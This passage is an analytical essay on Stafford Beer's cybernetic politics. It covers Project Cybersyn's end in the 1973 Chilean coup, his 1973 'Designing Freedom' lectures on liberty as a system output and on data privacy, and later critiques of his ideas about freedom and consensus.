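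Beer reached a similar verdict that month in the paper "On Decybernation". He judged the project a technical success but a probable failure as a new system of government, with an unclear result for the people. Officials were adopting the software and the operations room while ignoring the meters. He feared this would produce "an old system of government with some new tools", and that the tools could become instruments of oppression. He had made much the same complaint about institutions and reformers in 1969, and it still applied in Chile after a year and a half of work under a sympathetic president.

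Werner Ulrich had objected that an organisation built on Beer's model takes its goals from outside. He later published a critique of the Chilean project, and Beer replied to it in 1983. Ulrich's objection matters in the cotton mill, where a broken loom and a justified protest can both lower output. The software would report either as a departure from normal, and a manager could not tell from the report whether to repair something or to give way. Beer had already accepted part of this point in *Brain of the Firm*, where he wrote that management science "should not develop its own ideology; but it should attest to one". In Chile an elected government set the goals, which is a reasonable answer to the objection as long as that government stays in power.

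Cybersyn lasted until the coup of 11 September 1973. Three days earlier, Allende had asked the team to move the operations room into the palace. The new military rulers questioned people who had worked on Cybersyn but soon lost interest, and Medina recounts that one member of the military stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. The junta later sold most of the nationalised firms and so had little need for a system to manage them, which means its treatment of Cybersyn does not prove that the system was useless to a dictatorship.

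## The 1973 lectures: liberty as something a society produces

"Designing Freedom" is a series of six half-hour talks that Beer gave on Canadian radio in November 1973, two months after the coup ended his work in Chile. They were that year's Massey Lectures, an annual series on the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, which aired one talk a night, according to The Third System's *Designing Freedom*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The Massey Lectures* lists the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and Martin Luther King among the earlier speakers. The series gave Beer a much wider audience than he had in Washington. The talks came out as a book in 1974. In the third, "A Liberty Machine in Prototype", he reused the phrase "liberty machine" from the 1970 address but gave it a different meaning.

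### Liberty as an output

In 1970 Beer's liberty machine was a government, but by 1973 it was a whole society, which he described as a "dynamic viable system that has liberty as its output" (quoted by Munger). He was rejecting the more familiar view that a society is free to the extent that it has few constraints.

A lending library (not Beer's example) shows the difference. Suppose a town library owns 500 books and sets no return date. The first 500 borrowers can keep their books for good, leaving none for anyone else. If borrowers have to return a book after three weeks, each book can go out 17 times a year, which makes 8,500 loans. The return date makes the town less free if freedom is measured by the number of constraints, but more free if it is measured by what people can do. Beer cared about the second measure and wanted to design rules that raise it.

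It is hard to decide what to count, since a librarian who bought nothing but crime novels could also reach 8,500 loans. Earlier in 1973 Beer had given a public lecture about Chile, "Fanfare for Effective Freedom", which Thomas quotes. In it he concluded that anyone who knows a system's objectives can in principle calculate liberty from how effective the system is. A library can meet that condition by settling on an objective. This is harder for a country because people want different things from it, which is largely why it has political parties.

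The prototype in the title was the Chilean project. In "Fanfare" Beer had drawn a hopeful lesson from it: people might be able to compute forms of organisation that suit them both as individuals with a right to choose and as members of a society that also has that right. But the project provided little evidence about liberty, because Cybersyn's staff measured production and absenteeism, and the dials that might have registered how people felt never got past a small trial.

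### Choices that institutions make first

Beer also argued that much of the liberty people thought they had was an illusion, because institutions had already narrowed their choices. He took examples from education and publishing. A school, for instance, might choose the subjects, the textbooks and the examination, and leave a pupil to choose between two essay titles. If publishers print 2 of every 100 manuscripts they receive, readers can choose between those 2 but never hear of the other 98.

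In cybernetic terms, the school and the publisher reduce variety. Somebody has to, since few readers would go through 100 manuscripts to find a good one. Beer accepted this kind of limit, and Munger takes the capacity of a single human brain to be the threshold that mattered most to Beer. Beer therefore could not consistently object to the mere fact that institutions limit choices. His complaint makes more sense if it is about who limits them and whether the pupil or the reader can do anything about the result.

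Read that way, Beer's argument is stronger for schools than for publishing. A reader who dislikes one publisher's taste can turn to another, and an author can send a rejected manuscript elsewhere, but most children have only one school. "Illusion" also seems too strong, since a choice between two essay titles is still a choice. But Beer's point does weaken the common objection that his plans would interfere with choices people now make freely, because editors and education ministries have already shaped those choices, usually without asking anyone.

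### The "electronic mafia"

Beer told people who feared computers that the danger lay in who used them and how. He asked whether everyone should stand by complaining until somebody malevolent took over cybernetics and enslaved them. He warned, "An electronic mafia lurks around that corner."

Some of what Beer feared was already ordinary business practice. He said publishers were keeping electronic files on people's identities and interests, and linking them to mail-order schemes, credit systems and advertising. This lined people up "like a row of ducks" for conspicuous consumption. Unlike the threat of a tyrant in his 1970 address, this one doesn't require anyone to give an order. Munger sees it in today's algorithmic feeds, product recommendations and data brokers, and thinks Beer's fears were, if anything, understated.

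The warning is a good reason to build something better, but not to trust whoever builds it. Beer had just seen how quickly the builder can change, when ownership of the Chilean network passed from an elected government to a junta within a day on 11 September 1973.

Beer's alternative was a personal information system for the home. As Munger describes it, the user could look things up, read more about a news item, play music, play chess with a distant opponent and send information straight to a tax file. The user's instructions to the machine end with "AND DON'T TELL ANYONE ELSE UNLESS I SAY SO".

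Munger thinks this rules out collecting even anonymous totals, because the aim is to stop a person's behaviour from feeding back into the system and being used to shape that person's desires. Most people would read it only as a demand for privacy. The library shows why anonymity might not be enough. Suppose it keeps no names but counts loans, finds that few people borrow poetry and stops buying it. A reader who has told the library nothing now has fewer books to choose from because of what other people did.

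However, a library that keeps no counts can't find out that forty people are waiting for the same book. Ashby's limit on information applies here, since each fact that people withhold leaves the regulator with less information. Beer himself had relied on an anonymous total in the Cyberfolk meters.

The words "unless I say so" suggest a way to reconcile these. Someone who turns a dial means to send a message, while a library borrower just wants to read the book. On this reading, Beer objected only to totals that a company or ministry extracts from people's behavior, not to totals of what people choose to report. The library could then still ask its readers what to buy. This reading also fits his plan to let Chilean factories add private measures of their own.

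Consent still protects people poorly when refusing is expensive. If a bank charges 12 per cent interest to customers who keep their files closed and 8 per cent to those who open them, most borrowers will agree to open them. A tax office doesn't ask for consent. Munger would accept collection without consent, and argues that a state which gathered the data openly at the start would undercut the corporations that already combine it. That may be true, but it replaces Beer's condition with a different one, since citizens could no longer refuse.

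### What changed after 1970

In the 1973 lectures, Beer kept the central idea of the Washington address, that current information and better organisation could do what orders from above could not. He still had to answer the suspicion that any such scheme was totalitarian. His main addition was the citizen, who has a machine at home, a channel to the state and the right to keep quiet, whereas in Medina's account of the 1970 design, offices exchange information with one another. Accounts of the address also do not include the concern with schools and publishers, or the idea that a company might threaten liberty as much as a government does.

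The 1973 rule is hard to reconcile with the 1970 one. The liberty machine of 1970 was supposed to prevent tyranny by letting every office see the same figures. If a factory poisons a river, the health office will want to know who downstream has fallen ill. The 1970 rule would give it the records, while the 1973 rule would let each patient decide whether to share them. It might be sensible to share information about institutions and let people control information about themselves. That would settle most cases, but not this one, because the evidence against the factory consists of people's medical files. The 1973 rule is still an advance on Beer's talk to the health service administrators, in which he had only promised that somebody would solve the problem of confidentiality.

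The design still has no clear place for elections, courts or an organised opposition, and the consent rule makes this gap easier to see. If a publisher sells a reader's file anyway, somebody has to discover the sale, hear both sides and order the publisher to stop. The machine cannot do this for the reader, and the buyer may be the government. *Momentum and control*, a later conceptual paper that applies Beer's model and Ashby's law to democracy, also covers elections. It argues that democracies still run on nineteenth-century concepts, and that delays and distortions easily overwhelm them.

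### Three tests of freedom

Whether liberty can be an output depends on what liberty is. Thomas's paper, written at Northumbria University, is the most careful examination of this question in Beer's work. It starts with critics such as John Adams, who reviewed "Fanfare for Effective Freedom" in 1973 and called Beer's model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". Adams suggested reducing its message to a slogan for the workers, "Liberty is Control".

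Thomas replies with the three questions he takes from Ayer: what obstacles people meet, how wide their choices are, and who sets the boundaries. He finds something in Beer's work to match each one.

Requisite variety is the counterpart to obstacles. Thomas imagines a conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch. She gets what she wants if the caterers have both and she can tell them which. Control in this sense means having enough responses available, and it makes her free to choose, so Adams's slogan is less absurd than it sounds.

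On width, Thomas cites Bertrand Russell, who argued that nobody is free who lacks necessities such as food, drink and housing. Allende's coalition estimated before the election that half a million Chilean families were homeless, that another half million lived without adequate sewage disposal, drinking water or light, and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Ulrich had dismissed Cybersyn as a way to make workers better tools of production, closer to "managerial fascism" than to democratic socialism. Thomas answers that in a country with such poverty, producing more makes people freer. This is a fair case for linking output to liberty, but it doesn't answer Ulrich's complaint that the project missed a chance to make the workplace democratic, since a factory can raise production whether or not its workers have any say.

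The match for boundaries is much weaker. Thomas points to a discussion in *Decision and Control* of four ways people settle their beliefs, which Beer took from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce: tenacity, authority, reasoning from the terms of one's own language, and science, which Beer preferred. These four methods don't establish who may set limits for whom.

Ayer imagined a scientifically planned society whose members have plenty of choices and meet few obstacles. He held that nearly everyone would still call them unfree, because other people had fixed the pattern of their lives in advance. This matters for the 1973 lectures because a society designed to have liberty as its output could be like that. In the library, readers might have thousands of books and no queues, and never learn that a committee had removed every book critical of the mayor.

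For Chile, Thomas resorts to Popper's test of whether citizens can change their government without bloodshed, and judges that Allende was not hostile to democracy. Allende had sat in the senate for twenty-five years and lost three presidential elections before winning the fourth. This is decent evidence about Allende, though Popper's test concerns institutions. It is not evidence for or against Beer's model, because Thomas's judgment would have been the same if Cybersyn had never existed.

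Thomas concludes that Beer addressed all three aspects of freedom, that his critics ignored them, and that the debate therefore lacks clarity and precision. The debate does lack clarity and precision, since Adams, Ulrich and Beer often meant different things by the same word. But the charge against the critics is too sweeping, because Thomas himself says that the question of who sets the boundaries underlies what Adams, Rivett and Ulrich wrote. Adams was also precise on one important matter when he said that strengthening the controller is a problem only if people dispute the objectives, and that Beer and Allende seemed to find such a dispute unlikely.

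### Where disagreement fits

Some of Beer's more sympathetic readers think an organisation's members should set its boundaries themselves. Swann (2018), in *Towards an anarchist cybernetics*, reads him as an ally of groups that want to limit or reject command from above, and defends cybernetics against the charge that it is technocratic. A text reproduced by the P2P Foundation borrows directly from the 1973 lectures when it describes anarchist organisation as "a system designed to produce freedom". Letting members set the boundaries answers Ayer's third question in principle, although Swann admits that nobody yet knows how such a cybernetics would work among activists.

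People in a group without bosses still disagree, and the group can still put pressure on dissenters. Fox (2023), in *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, examines this problem using the ideas of the French philosopher Jacques Rancière. For Rancière, democracy happens when people disrupt unequal relations of power by insisting that everyone is equal, and an emphasis on consensus can stop them from doing so. Fox concludes that good procedures are not enough for organisations run on cybernetic lines, which also need "spaces of dissent" where members can disagree openly.

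This challenges any theory built on homeostasis, because a system that stays stable by adjusting to disturbances will tend to treat a protest as one more disturbance. Beer thought institutions treated their reformers this way.

Beer himself criticized group decision by consensus in a lecture to the British Institute of Management that Fox discusses. He called it a "mediocrity machine" and said it spread responsibility so widely that nobody could trace a bad decision. (This is hard to reconcile with his liking for reciprocal vetoes, which also continue until everyone can accept the result.) He wanted to pass each decision down to the people who knew most about it, on the principle that "information constitutes authority".

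Fox thinks the first two criticisms confuse consensus with unanimity. In many groups, members keep the veto for matters of principle and can otherwise stand aside, which records an objection without blocking the decision. Premium Collective, one of the organisations in the thesis, reached inventive decisions by consensus when in difficulty, helped by strong trust among its members. Fox takes Beer's third point more seriously, and it works well when a question has an expert. But like the 1970 formula about competent information, it is little help when people disagree about what matters rather than the facts.

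Fox's evidence comes mostly from organisations small enough for every member to take part in running them. The thesis deliberately leaves out representative democracy and the question of how to scale participation up. Beer's last attempt at discussion without managers, Team Syntegrity (published in 1994), was also limited to small groups. He said it aimed at "perfect democracy", but it needed exactly thirty people. Members of a group that size can come to trust one another enough to object without leaving, but most people in a country are strangers, so those who oppose the government need protection that doesn't depend on anyone trusting them.
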